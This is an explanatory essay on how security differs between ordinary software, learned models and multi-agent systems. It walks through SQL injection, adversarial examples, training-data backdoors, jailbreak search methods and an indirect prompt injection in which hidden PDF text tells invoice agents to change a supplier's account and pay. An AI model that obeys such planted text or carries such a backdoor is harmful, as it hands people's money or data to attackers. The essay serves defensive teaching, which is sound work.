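# How security problems differ between ordinary software, learned models and systems of interacting agents

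## What does conventional software security assume?

Computer security is the practice of controlling who may use a computer system, read what it holds or change it. For most of the field's history, those systems were programs that people wrote line by line, and practitioners developed their terms and methods for such programs. Organisations now also run learned models, whose behaviour comes from training data, and groups of AI agents that read messages, share records and spend money on somebody's behalf. An attacker can target the code, the model or the traffic between agents, and a defence that works against one kind of attack often does little against another. The reasons lie in what defenders of ordinary software assume.

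### The basic vocabulary

Suppose an office pays a company's suppliers. Suppliers look up their invoices through a form on a website, a database holds the invoices and bank details, and a payment program sends transfers to the bank. The money and the records are the office's *assets*, the things worth protecting. An *attacker* is anyone who tries to misuse them, such as a stranger on the internet, a dishonest supplier or an employee. A *threat model* specifies what the office protects, from whom, and what that attacker can see and change. A supplier can type into the form but cannot read the program behind it, while an employee may be able to do both. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder named the legitimate user who turns intruder as the biggest complication for a shared computer.

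They sorted security violations into the unauthorised release of information, its unauthorised modification and the unauthorised denial of its use. The corresponding goals are now called *confidentiality*, *integrity* and *availability*. *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets them out for federal agencies. Confidentiality fails when a supplier's bank details reach someone with no right to them. Integrity fails when someone swaps the account number on an invoice, which a thief can do without reading the old one. Availability fails when the database is down and the office can't pay anyone.

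A *vulnerability* is a weakness that lets an attacker break the system's rules, though specialists disagree about how broadly to define it. NIST's glossary entry *vulnerability* lists more than a dozen definitions. The narrowest covers only errors in software that permit unintended behaviour, while others include weaknesses in procedures and internal controls. *Vulnerability*, by CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, is broader still. It covers any conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an "explicit or implicit security policy", including those caused by design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems. Two programs that each work correctly can therefore form a vulnerability together, which the narrowest definition would exclude. CERT/CC's broader definition is more useful for models and agents.

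An *exploit* is a working method for turning a vulnerability into harm. A *zero-day attack* exploits a vulnerability that the defenders do not yet know about. A *patch* is a change to installed software that corrects a problem or adds a capability. An organisation can also respond to a vulnerability by putting a firewall in front of the software, switching off the affected feature or buying insurance. But only a patch, update or upgrade can remove the vulnerability completely and keep the software's functions (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022, *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*).

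### One attack and its repair

The supplier form gives attackers a well-known way in. When a supplier types its name into the form, the program should send the database a query, written in a language called SQL, for that supplier's invoices. Suppose the programmer built the query by joining pieces of text: a fixed opening that requests invoices under a certain name, a quotation mark, whatever the visitor typed, and a closing quotation mark. The database receives a single string, with nothing to mark which characters came from the programmer and which from the visitor.

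An ordinary name causes no trouble, but if the visitor types a quotation mark, the database treats the name as ending there and reads the rest of the input as SQL. An attacker who then adds a condition that is true of every row gets every supplier's invoices. If the form's database account can also change records, variants of the attack may alter bank details. This kind of attack is called *SQL injection*. The *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, an organisation that publishes guidance on web security, traces the flaw to programs that build queries by joining strings and include user input among those strings.

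The standard repair is the *parameterised query*. The programmer writes the complete question in advance and leaves a placeholder where the name will go:

`SELECT invoice_no, amount FROM invoices WHERE supplier_name = ?`

The program then passes the visitor's text separately, as a value for the placeholder, so the text cannot change the structure of the query. If an attacker submits the same input as before, the database searches for a supplier whose name is exactly those characters, quotation marks included, and finds none.

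This repair works without anyone having to list dangerous inputs or guess what the next attacker will try, because no value in that position can become a command. OWASP strongly discourages the older alternative, *escaping*, in which the program marks special characters in the input so that they lose their special meaning. The details of escaping differ between databases, and OWASP does not guarantee that it will stop every injection. As a second line of defence, OWASP also recommends giving each application its own database account with as few rights as possible. The form that looks up invoices, for example, only needs to read one table.

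### What the repair takes for granted

The repair works because the supplier form has several properties. Someone can state what the form should do, which is to show a supplier its own invoices and nobody else's. That statement is a *specification*, and it gives "insecure" a definite meaning. Code and data can be sent to the database separately, so it never has to treat a supplier's name as an instruction. Permissions are explicit, so an administrator can print the list of tables that the form's account may read. The flaw has a specific location, the line that joins the strings, and a second programmer can find it by reading the code. The office can also test the repair by replaying the old attack, confirming that it fails, and checking that honest suppliers still get their invoices.

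Saltzer and Schroeder did not think good engineering of this kind would be enough. A secure system has to prevent *all* unauthorised use, and to prove that it does, someone must show that they have anticipated every possible threat. In penetration exercises on many general-purpose systems at the time, users had always reached information they had no right to. Since nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight design principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious.

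| Principle | Meaning | In the invoice office |
|---|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | Keep the protective parts small enough to inspect line by line | One short module checks all payments |
| Fail-safe defaults | Refuse access unless a rule grants it | A new account can pay nobody until someone adds the right |
| Complete mediation | Check every access for authority | The payment program checks the clerk's rights at each transfer |
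| Open design | Rely on secret keys, never on a secret design | A thief who reads the form's code gains no access |
| Separation of privilege | Require two keys where feasible | Two people approve a large transfer |
| Least privilege | Give each program and user only the permissions the task needs | The form can read invoices but cannot edit bank details |
| Least common mechanism | Minimise the machinery that all users share | Two suppliers' sessions never use the same temporary file |
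| Psychological acceptability | Make the safe way easy to use | Clerks can follow the approval rules without workarounds |

Refusing access by default is preferred because of how mistakes come to light. An error in a rule that grants access usually locks out a legitimate user, who complains. An error in a rule that excludes people tends to let someone in, and nobody may notice. Complete mediation requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. That is manageable when a clerk logs in and clicks a button, but much harder when one program makes a request on behalf of another that is acting on an email.

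### Where ordinary software falls short

Real software often doesn't meet these assumptions. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) found that least privilege and separation of privilege had become staples of security practice, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive".

The assumptions behind the repair of the supplier form also don't fully hold. Specifications are seldom complete, and many rules exist only as shared expectations, which CERT/CC calls "implicit security policy". Even in SQL, the separation of code and data is incomplete. A placeholder can stand for a supplier's name, but not for a table name, a column name or the sort direction. For these, OWASP advises programmers to pick the text from a fixed list inside the program.

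Explicit permissions may still be far too broad. OWASP describes setups of Microsoft's database server in which web applications needed the right to run stored procedures (queries kept inside the database), which the ordinary reading and writing roles lacked. Some administrators therefore ran the applications as database owner, so an attacker who broke into the server gained full control of the data. A list of permissions also does not show everyone who can gain access. In Saltzer and Schroeder's example, finding out whether a user, O'Hara, can get at a certain file means checking whether O'Hara is on the file's list, whether O'Hara can change the list, whether O'Hara can change who may change it, and so on. Permissions also control the release of information much better than its later use. A tax adviser may rightly see a client's income and then pass it to a firm that compiles mailing lists.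 In 1975, the few systems that could attach restrictions on later use to data did so incompletely.

Fixing a software flaw takes longer in practice than in principle. Souppaya and Scarfone note that a patch may appear weeks or months after the flaw becomes public, or never if the vendor no longer supports the product. An organisation may also have to wait for a scheduled outage or test the patch against other software before installing it.

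So ordinary software differs from learned models and agents in degree. Its assumptions hold often enough for engineers to organise their work around them, and where one fails, an engineer can often find the gap and contain it, as with OWASP's fixed list of table names.

### Models, agents and the protocols between them

In a conventional program, developers write the rules that turn inputs into outputs. With a *learned model*, they supply data and a training procedure, and the procedure infers the rules. *Threat Modeling for AI*, by Intel researchers Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), notes that this matters for security because developers influence the model's logic through the material they derive it from instead of editing it directly. Training produces a large collection of numbers called *weights*, and a programmer who reads them all will not find a line that means "pay only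 approved invoices".

A *language model* is a learned model that receives text and produces a continuation, one small piece at a time. By itself it can only produce output. An *agent* is a program in which such a model chooses actions and carries them out through *tools*, such as a database query or a bank transfer. The model receives a task and a description of the available tools, then writes a request to use one. Ordinary code executes the request and adds the result to the model's text, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, stresses that a bare language model takes one input and returns one output, while an agent keeps information from one step to the next, follows plans and changes things outside itself. A *multi-agent system* consists of two or more separately addressable agents whose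 outputs can affect one another.

Suppose the invoice office now hands its clerical work to three agents. A *reader agent* opens suppliers' emails and extracts the invoices. An *orchestrator*, an agent that divides a task and delegates the parts to other agents, plans what to do with the invoices. A *payments agent* can transfer money. All three use the office's database and a common memory, a store of notes that persists from one job to the next. Saltzer and Schroeder regarded every shared mechanism as a potential path for information between users, and the common memory is designed to be one.

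Agents from different makers need common conventions to work with tools and with one another. The two relevant protocols, the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP) and *Agent2Agent* (A2A), are both projects of the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source software. The foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* describes MCP as connecting agents to tools and data sources, and A2A as connecting agents to each other.

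The AI company Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) so that developers would not have to write a separate connection for every data source. An AI application, the *host*, contains a *client* that connects to *servers*, and each server offers tools, data or ready-made prompts. In the invoice office, the bank connection could be an MCP server with a transfer tool. The payments agent's model would read the tool's description and fill in the account and the amount, and the client would send the request. The project reported close to half a billion downloads a month across its main development kits when it released a new version on 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The new version removed sessions, so each request now carries its own protocol version and client details. To keep information between calls, a server can issue a reference for the model to pass back as an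 argument.

The Model Context Protocol specification treats tools as arbitrary code execution, one of the most dangerous things a program can permit. It requires a host to obtain the user's consent before invoking any tool, and the host should not trust a tool's description unless it comes from a trusted server. The protocol cannot enforce these principles itself, so application developers are responsible for enforcing them.

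A2A is the younger of the two. Google launched it in April 2025, and its first stable specification followed in March 2026, according to Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). Huawei already uses it to connect its phone assistant with the agents inside apps. An agent publishes an *agent card*, a structured description of its skills, its address and its security requirements. Another agent reads the card and sends a message or opens a *task*, which can run for a long time, report progress and pause for further input or authorisation. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant manager's agent that bargains with suppliers' agents over A2A and checks the restaurant's stock over MCP. Similarly, the invoice office's orchestrator could ask a supplier's agent for a missing order number over A2A, then look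 up the order over MCP.

The office does not need to know how the supplier's agent works, but it also cannot check how the agent produced its answer. A digital signature on the agent card lets the office verify that nobody has altered the card, but not that the agent behaves as the card describes.

### Three levels

The office now has weaknesses at three levels. The *software level* consists of a system's code, networks, accounts and permissions, whose behaviour programmers wrote down. The *model level* is the learned model, whose behaviour comes from training data and is stored in numerical weights. The *interaction level* consists of the messages, shared memory, delegated permissions and joint decisions that connect agents. Chu uses seven layers, but three are enough to separate the assumptions.

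SQL injection through the supplier form is an attack at the software level. If the reader agent accepts a doctored invoice as genuine while all the code runs as written, the weakness is at the model level. If the payments agent sends money because the orchestrator relayed an approval that nobody gave, the weakness is at the interaction level. A single attack can also cross levels. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe a conventional code injection flaw that lets an attacker manipulate a model's inputs. The attacker can then use *prompt injection*, text that makes a language model follow the attacker's instructions, to affect downstream users and agents.

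## How can a learned model be attacked when its code has no bug?

Suppose the invoice office adds a *classifier*, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to check scanned invoices. The classifier computes a score from the pixels of a scan. A score above zero means "genuine" and a score below zero means "doctored". The code loads the scan, computes the score and compares it with zero, exactly as its programmers intended. A fraudster may still get a doctored invoice through by exploiting a weakness in the rule that the classifier learned in training.

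Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's current taxonomy of such attacks, classify them by the stage at which they happen, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker controls and knows. A *white-box* attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. A *black-box* attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs. The main classes each have a rough counterpart in ordinary software:

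| What the attacker touches | Attack | What the attacker gains | Nearest software attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs to a finished model | Evasion | A wrong answer | Crafted input, such as SQL injection |
| Training data | Poisoning, including backdoors | A model that fails generally or on cue | Malicious code in a software library |
| Questions and answers | Model extraction | A copy of the model, or details of it | Reverse engineering |
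| Questions and answers | Membership inference, data extraction | Facts about the training data | Working out one person's record from published totals |
| The user's own prompt | Jailbreak | Output the developer tried to prevent | Getting round an access check |

### Altered inputs

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. The reason this works is easiest to see in a linear classifier. Let x be the list of pixel values in a scan and w the list of weights that the classifier learned, one for each pixel. The score is

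w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose the fraudster wants a higher score but can change each pixel by at most a small amount ε. The best plan is to raise every pixel that has a positive weight and lower every pixel that has a negative one. In symbols, the fraudster adds ε·sign(w) to the scan, and the score rises by

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Every pixel's change now raises the score, so the changes add up. If a scan has 10,000 pixels on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the weights have an average size of 0.01, and ε = 0.01, the score rises by 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 1.0. A doctored invoice that scored −0.6 would then score 0.4 and pass, though no pixel has changed by more than 1% of the range from black to white.

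Random specks of the same size would shift the score far less, because some would raise it and others would lower it. If every weight had size 0.01, the typical shift would be about 0.01, a hundredth of what the fraudster achieves. A classifier can therefore work well despite dirty scanner glass and still fail against someone who knows the weights.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave this derivation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They stressed that the shift grows with the number of inputs, while the largest change to any single input stays the same. In one test, a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%. When they changed each pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction, the error rate rose to 99%, though people can still read such digits.

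A deep network passes its input through many layers, so the influence of one pixel depends on the others and there is no fixed list w. But an attacker can calculate the *gradient*, which gives, for each pixel, how fast the network's error J would rise if that pixel's value rose slightly. For small changes the gradient plays the part of w, and the attacker adds

η = ε·sign(∇ₓJ)

This is the *fast gradient sign method*. It needs only *backpropagation*, the calculation that training uses to work out how to adjust the weights to reduce the error. The attacker uses it to change the input so that the error increases, and leaves the weights alone. With ε = 0.25, the method made one network for handwritten digits misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On a network for photographs, Goodfellow and colleagues changed the predicted label with an ε of 0.007, about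 the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

The conclusion that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models is at best partly right. If it were literally true, a photograph and its altered version would lie in the same *linear region*, a set of inputs over which the network's output is an exactly linear function. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this directly and found that the two lie in different regions, and that the network is *less* linear along the attack direction than along a random one. The gradient is still a good guide to where a network will fail.

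Attackers don't always need the model's gradient. Vassilev and colleagues describe black-box methods that use the model's answers to estimate how to change an input, typically in fewer than 1,000 queries. Other researchers have fooled face recognition with printed spectacle frames and a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers. Criminals often use simpler methods. Researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The makers of these pages had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than calculating what to change.

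SQL injection also relies on an input that the programmer did not foresee, but it happens because the database runs data as code. The programmer can fix that cleanly by escaping special characters or sending the data separately from the code. Neither fix applies to an altered scan, which contains only pixel values where pixel values belong. Nor could anyone write down which arrangements of 10,000 pixels make up a genuine invoice, which is why the office trained a model.

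### Why an attack on one model works on another

Keeping the weights secret does not reliably protect the office's classifier. A fraudster can train a *substitute* model on similar invoices, use its weights to craft an adversarial example against it, and send that example to the office. Such attacks often succeed, even when the two models have different designs and learned from different samples of data. A software exploit also works on many machines, but those machines all run the same flawed program, whereas the two models may share no code or weights.

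*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traced this *transfer* to the data. Training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that predicts the right label. Some of these patterns, such as ears or a tail in a photograph, survive small changes to the image. Others, called *non-robust features*, predict the label well but are so faint that a tiny change can reverse them. Two models trained on similar photographs tend to learn the same non-robust features, so an alteration that reverses them for one model also reverses them for the other.

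To test this, they altered photographs slightly so that an ordinary model put each one in a different category, then relabelled each to match. A photograph of a dog might now be labelled "cat", so the whole collection looked mislabelled to a person. They trained a new model only on these images and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories, it was right 63.3% of the time, against 95.3% for a model trained on the original images. The faint patterns must therefore have carried real information about the categories. In another version, they gave all the images from each category the same wrong label, so that a model relying on the visible patterns would consistently give wrong answers. Accuracy was still 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing.

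They then trained five network designs on a collection of this kind. The original model's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from the collection, as the shared-features explanation predicts. The explanation doesn't cover every adversarial example, though. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that another researcher had built some that do not use non-robust features.

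A newer explanation is that networks are vulnerable because of how they store concepts. A network can represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, an arrangement called *superposition*. The concepts then have to overlap, so a change that affects one also affects those it overlaps with. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) showed in artificial settings that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable. It also found that models trained on similar data develop similar overlaps, which would explain why attacks transfer between them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports that in toy models, changing the amount of superposition changes robustness, and changing robustness changes the amount of superposition. For ResNet18, a real image network, there is evidence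 only for the second effect, because nobody has a way to set the amount of superposition directly. This explanation is compatible with the earlier one, which concerns the patterns a model learns rather than how it stores them.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can reach the training data can change the model itself. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish *availability poisoning*, which makes a model worse at everything, from *targeted poisoning*, which changes its answers on a few chosen inputs. A *backdoor* makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a *trigger*, such as a small patch in an image or an unusual phrase. If the invoice office retrains its classifier every month on the scans it receives, any supplier can contribute training data. Attackers tried something similar on Gmail, whose spam filter kept learning from new mail. They sent millions of emails to try to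 make the filter let later ones through.

Language models learn largely from public web pages, and researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of them. That would make large models safer, since they train on more text and the attacker would have to plant more pages. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion *parameters* (the adjustable numbers in a model). They gave each model about 20 *tokens* (pieces of words) of training text per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and repeated each run three times. Including some extra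 runs with more or less text, they trained 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by *perplexity*, which is low for predictable text and high for nonsense. They counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50.

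Training on 100 poisoned documents did not create the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. That model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect it.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in two other experiments. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In the other, Souly and colleagues used *fine-tuning*, the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, to teach a model to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

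The experiments do not show that anyone can plant a lasting backdoor in a commercial assistant. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives realistic fine-tuning and safety training, and they called earlier findings on that question inconclusive. When they continued training the English-to-German model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and a backdoor that makes an agent take a harmful action in one particular situation might need more examples. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters. They also inserted the documents themselves, so the study did not measure how hard it is to get them into a developer's collection. That may be feasible, because some published datasets are lists of web addresses. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker can buy a domain on such a list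 and replace its pages.

A poisoned document resembles malicious code hidden in a software library, since both arrive through a supplier that the victim trusts. A programmer can look for malicious code by reading the library's source, but nobody can find a trigger by reading a model's weights. Ordinary testing doesn't help much either, because a backdoored model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Publishers can issue a *cryptographic hash*, a short fingerprint of a file, so that developers can detect pages that have changed since the dataset was compiled, but it won't reveal pages that were poisoned from the start. Methods that try to reconstruct the trigger from the finished model generally assume a fixed pattern, and attackers have developed triggers that vary. Vassilev and colleagues also cite a result that, without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor cannot be distinguished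 from a pattern that occurs naturally in the data.

Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker must choose the poisoned documents first, which gives the developer one advantage, the chance to inspect both the data and the trained model afterwards.

### Learning secrets from the answers

In *model extraction*, an attacker reconstructs a model, or learns about its design, by sending it inputs and studying the answers. A linear classifier is easy to copy if it reports exact scores. An all-black scan, in which every pixel is 0, reveals any constant that the classifier adds to the score. A scan with one white pixel then reveals that pixel's weight. Copying the office's classifier would take 10,001 queries, one for the constant and one for each of the 10,000 weights.

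Larger models are much harder to extract. Vassilev and colleagues cite proofs that exact extraction is impossible in general, and that even building a copy that behaves the same can take an impractical amount of computation. But researchers have partially extracted commercial language models that they could only query, recovering one layer of weights, up to symmetries, and the size of the models' internal representation. A copy also helps with other attacks, because the attacker can study it with white-box access.

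Reverse engineers do much the same when they work out how a program behaves by running it. They often have the program file, while someone extracting a model may have only a paid account. Each query can look like one from an honest customer. Providers can limit the number of queries and watch for suspicious patterns, but a determined attacker with enough resources can evade both measures.

Other attacks can reveal information about the training data. In *membership inference*, the attacker tries to find out whether the data included a particular record. Training reduces a model's error on the examples it learned from, so the simplest method is to measure the model's error on the record and guess "member" if it is below a threshold, such as the average error on training examples. A correct guess can be harmful by itself. If the model was trained on data from a study of patients with a rare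 disease, correctly guessing that a named person's record was included reveals that the person has the disease.

*Data extraction* recovers training text from the model. Language models memorise some passages word for word, and an attacker who supplies the start of one may get the rest, sometimes including email addresses and phone numbers. Attackers can recover more of a passage when they already know more about it, and larger models tend to reproduce more.

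The main protection is *differential privacy*, a way of adding randomness during training. It limits how much the result can depend on any one record. In its basic form, if D and D′ are two datasets that differ by a single record, then for every possible set of outcomes S,

P(training on D gives a result in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a result in S)

This ε is a privacy parameter, unrelated to the size of a change to a pixel. When it is close to zero, the two probabilities are almost equal, so nobody can reliably tell whether the record was included. Small values reduce accuracy, so organisations often choose large ones. The 2020 US census release used ε = 19.61, which would allow the two probabilities to differ by a factor of more than 300 million. The actual leakage may be much lower, since the formula describes the worst case. Vassilev and colleagues therefore recommend also testing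 trained models with real privacy attacks. Differential privacy does not prevent model extraction, because it protects the records, not the model.

Statistical agencies have long faced a related problem, in which someone combines published totals to work out one person's answers. An agency can at least remove that person's row from the database before it publishes again. A trained model has no row to delete, so to remove a record's influence completely, the developer has to retrain the model without it, either from the beginning or from a version saved before the record was used. Faster methods adjust the existing weights but give weaker guarantees that the influence is gone.

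### Jailbreaks

A *jailbreak* is a user-written prompt that gets around the restrictions a developer has placed on a model's output. It differs from indirect prompt injection, in which a third party plants text in something the model reads, such as an email.

A language model first learns from a vast range of text, and developers usually add these restrictions later by training it to refuse certain requests. Vassilev and colleagues describe two reasons why refusals fail. First, developers train the model both to follow instructions and to avoid harm, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. Second, safety training covers fewer kinds of text than the original training did, so the model may be able to answer a request in an uncommon language but never have learned to refuse it.

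Attackers can automate the search by having one model generate prompts and a second rate the target's replies, then using the ratings to improve the first model's next attempt. Attackers can also adapt the gradient method to text and run it on a model whose weights are public. Some of the resulting prompts also work on commercial models whose weights are secret, much as adversarial images transfer between classifiers. Anyone who has a model's weights may not need such a prompt, since further training can remove the refusals.

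Jailbreaking differs from getting round an access check because a model's refusal comes from the same weights that could produce the forbidden answer. In the office's payment program, the check is code that runs before every transfer, and the transfer cannot go ahead without it. Developers can put a separate filter before or after a model, but the filter is often another language model with its own weaknesses, and it may fail on the same prompts.

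### Why so many defences failed

Goodfellow and colleagues also proposed a defence called *adversarial training*, in which the developer creates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model the correct answers to them. This reduced their digit network's error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% in two versions, as expected given that random noise is a weak attack.

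Many later defences did even better in their inventors' tests but failed against an *adaptive attack*, one designed with knowledge of the defence. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke several defences that had only hidden the gradient. Suppose the office rounds every pixel value before it reaches the classifier. Rounding gives the same result for most small changes, so the calculated gradient is zero and the fast gradient sign method has no direction to follow. But the classifier is still vulnerable. An attacker can recover a direction by replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient, while keeping the rounding when running the model. Tramèr and colleagues later defeated 13 more defences with attacks tailored to each.

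The supplier form's parameterised query stops new injections as well as old ones. But when a known attack on a model stops working, the office still knows little about whether the next one will work. Vassilev and colleagues therefore advise anyone who proposes a defence to also try hard to break it. They add that this is difficult and slow, so many evaluations are still not rigorous enough.

### What a guarantee costs

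*Certified robustness* replaces such tests with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer. One method, *randomised smoothing*, runs the classifier on many copies of the input, each with different random noise, and returns the most common answer. A small change to the original scan hardly affects the whole cloud of noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a clear majority. Suppose the noise on each pixel follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the leading answer comes up with probability at least p. The answer is then safe against every change whose length is below

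R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16. The fraudster's earlier alteration moved 10,000 pixels by 0.01 each. Its length is therefore 1.0, which is less than R, so the guarantee covers it.

The noise is fifty times as large as the fraudster's change to each pixel, so the classifier has to recognise invoices through heavy speckle and will make more mistakes on clean ones. The office can only estimate p by sampling, so it has to run the classifier many times for every scan. Scans without a clear majority get no useful guarantee. The proof shows only that the answer will stay the same, not that it is correct. It covers only changes that are small by this measure, and cropping a scan or shifting it sideways can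 change many pixels a great deal.

*Formal verification* instead analyses the network's arithmetic to prove that no small change can alter its answer. It avoids the noise, but it takes a lot of computation and works poorly on large networks and some of their operations. Adversarial training takes less computation than a proof and has held up better than most other defences, but it slows training, usually reduces accuracy on normal inputs and provides no guarantee of robustness.

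Robustness remains an open problem. Vassilev and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs found in cryptography, and that leading language models were still vulnerable to many kinds of jailbreak. Later that year, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues judged in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that more than a decade of research on adversarial images had brought little progress. They compare such weaknesses to Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors that has no general patch. Engineers block the known Spectre exploits and add safeguards that make new ones harder to develop. Sinha and colleagues likewise recommend designing AI systems to stay secure when the model is wrong. In the invoice office, a large payment could require a second person's approval even when the classifier labels the invoice genuine with high confidence.

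## Why can prompt injection not be fixed the way SQL injection was?

Suppose a thief sends the invoice office a PDF that looks like an ordinary invoice from its timber supplier but contains a line of white text on the white page. A clerk who opens the file doesn't see the line, but the program that converts the PDF to text for the reader agent copies it along with the rest. The line contains a new account number for the supplier and an instruction to update the records and pay today. If the agents comply, the thief has carried out an indirect prompt injection.

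The attack resembles the SQL injection through the supplier form. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that he chose the name "prompt injection" because both attacks result from joining trusted and untrusted text into one string. Parameterised queries removed the need to do this in SQL, but nobody has found an equivalent that works inside a language model.

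### One sequence of tokens

A database that receives a parameterised query fixes the query's structure before it looks at the supplier's name. The reader agent's model gets everything together. The surrounding program joins the developer's instructions, the clerk's request, the descriptions of the tools and the text of the invoice, then cuts the result into tokens, t₁ to tₙ. The model computes

P(tₙ₊₁ | t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

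which is the probability of each possible next token, given all the earlier ones. Repeating this calculation produces all of the model's output, including any request to use a tool.

Developers put special tokens between the parts to mark where the instructions stop and the invoice starts, but these markers are tokens in the same sequence. During training, the model learned to give text after some markers more authority than text after others. This is a learned tendency stored in its weights, and nothing in the calculation stops the invoice's tokens from making a transfer request more likely. The office can't block the invoice's influence entirely, because the agent has to take the amount and the order number from it.

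| | SQL injection | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| What the program joins | A query and a visitor's text | Instructions and a document |
| What separates commands from data | The grammar of the query language | Habits the model learned in training |
| What the attacker needs | A character that ends the data, such as a quotation mark | Any wording that changes the model's next action |
| Complete repair | Send the value separately | None known inside the model |
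| How to check the repair | Read the code and see that every value has a placeholder | Try many attacks, which leaves the next one untested |

### Why the flaw may be permanent

The best-known argument that prompt injection will not be fully fixed comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises organisations on computer security. SQL injection and several other classic attacks get a machine to run data as instructions. Fixes for these attacks work because the machine already processes data and instructions differently, so engineers can enforce the difference. A language model has no such difference to enforce, since for the model "there is only ever 'next token'". Training a model to favour instructions, marking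 the data and scanning for attacks all try to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it. David C therefore thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.

The argument explains why a developer of a current language model cannot prove that an invoice will never trigger a transfer. It does not establish a minimum for how often attacks succeed, so the success rate could in principle become very small. A future model that processed instructions and data differently would need a new analysis.

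David C suggests that developers stop thinking of prompt injection as code injection and treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase adapts an idea from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and choose a file for its debugging output. Administrators had given the compiler permission to write in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics there, but the directory also held the company's billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and chose it for the debugging output. Because the compiler was allowed to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the records.

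The compiler had permission to write to the billing file, although the customer did not. Hardy argued that the compiler held authority from both the customer and the company, and could not specify which authority it was using for a given write. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until someone gave the compiler its extra permission. Checking for particular file names would not have helped for long, because other files were also sensitive and some customers had legitimate reasons to write in that directory.

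Hardy's solution was the *capability*, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would give it another for the debugging output. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it just by giving its name.

The payments agent is in a similar position, because it holds the office's authority to move money and acts on text that a supplier wrote. But a programmer could find the two places where Hardy's compiler wrote a file and attach the right authority to each. A model's weights have no single place that determines whose wishes a transfer serves, because the model produces the request from all the tokens together. This is why David C considers a model inherently confusable, whereas engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy. Capabilities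 can still limit which accounts the agent can pay, but they do so from outside the model.

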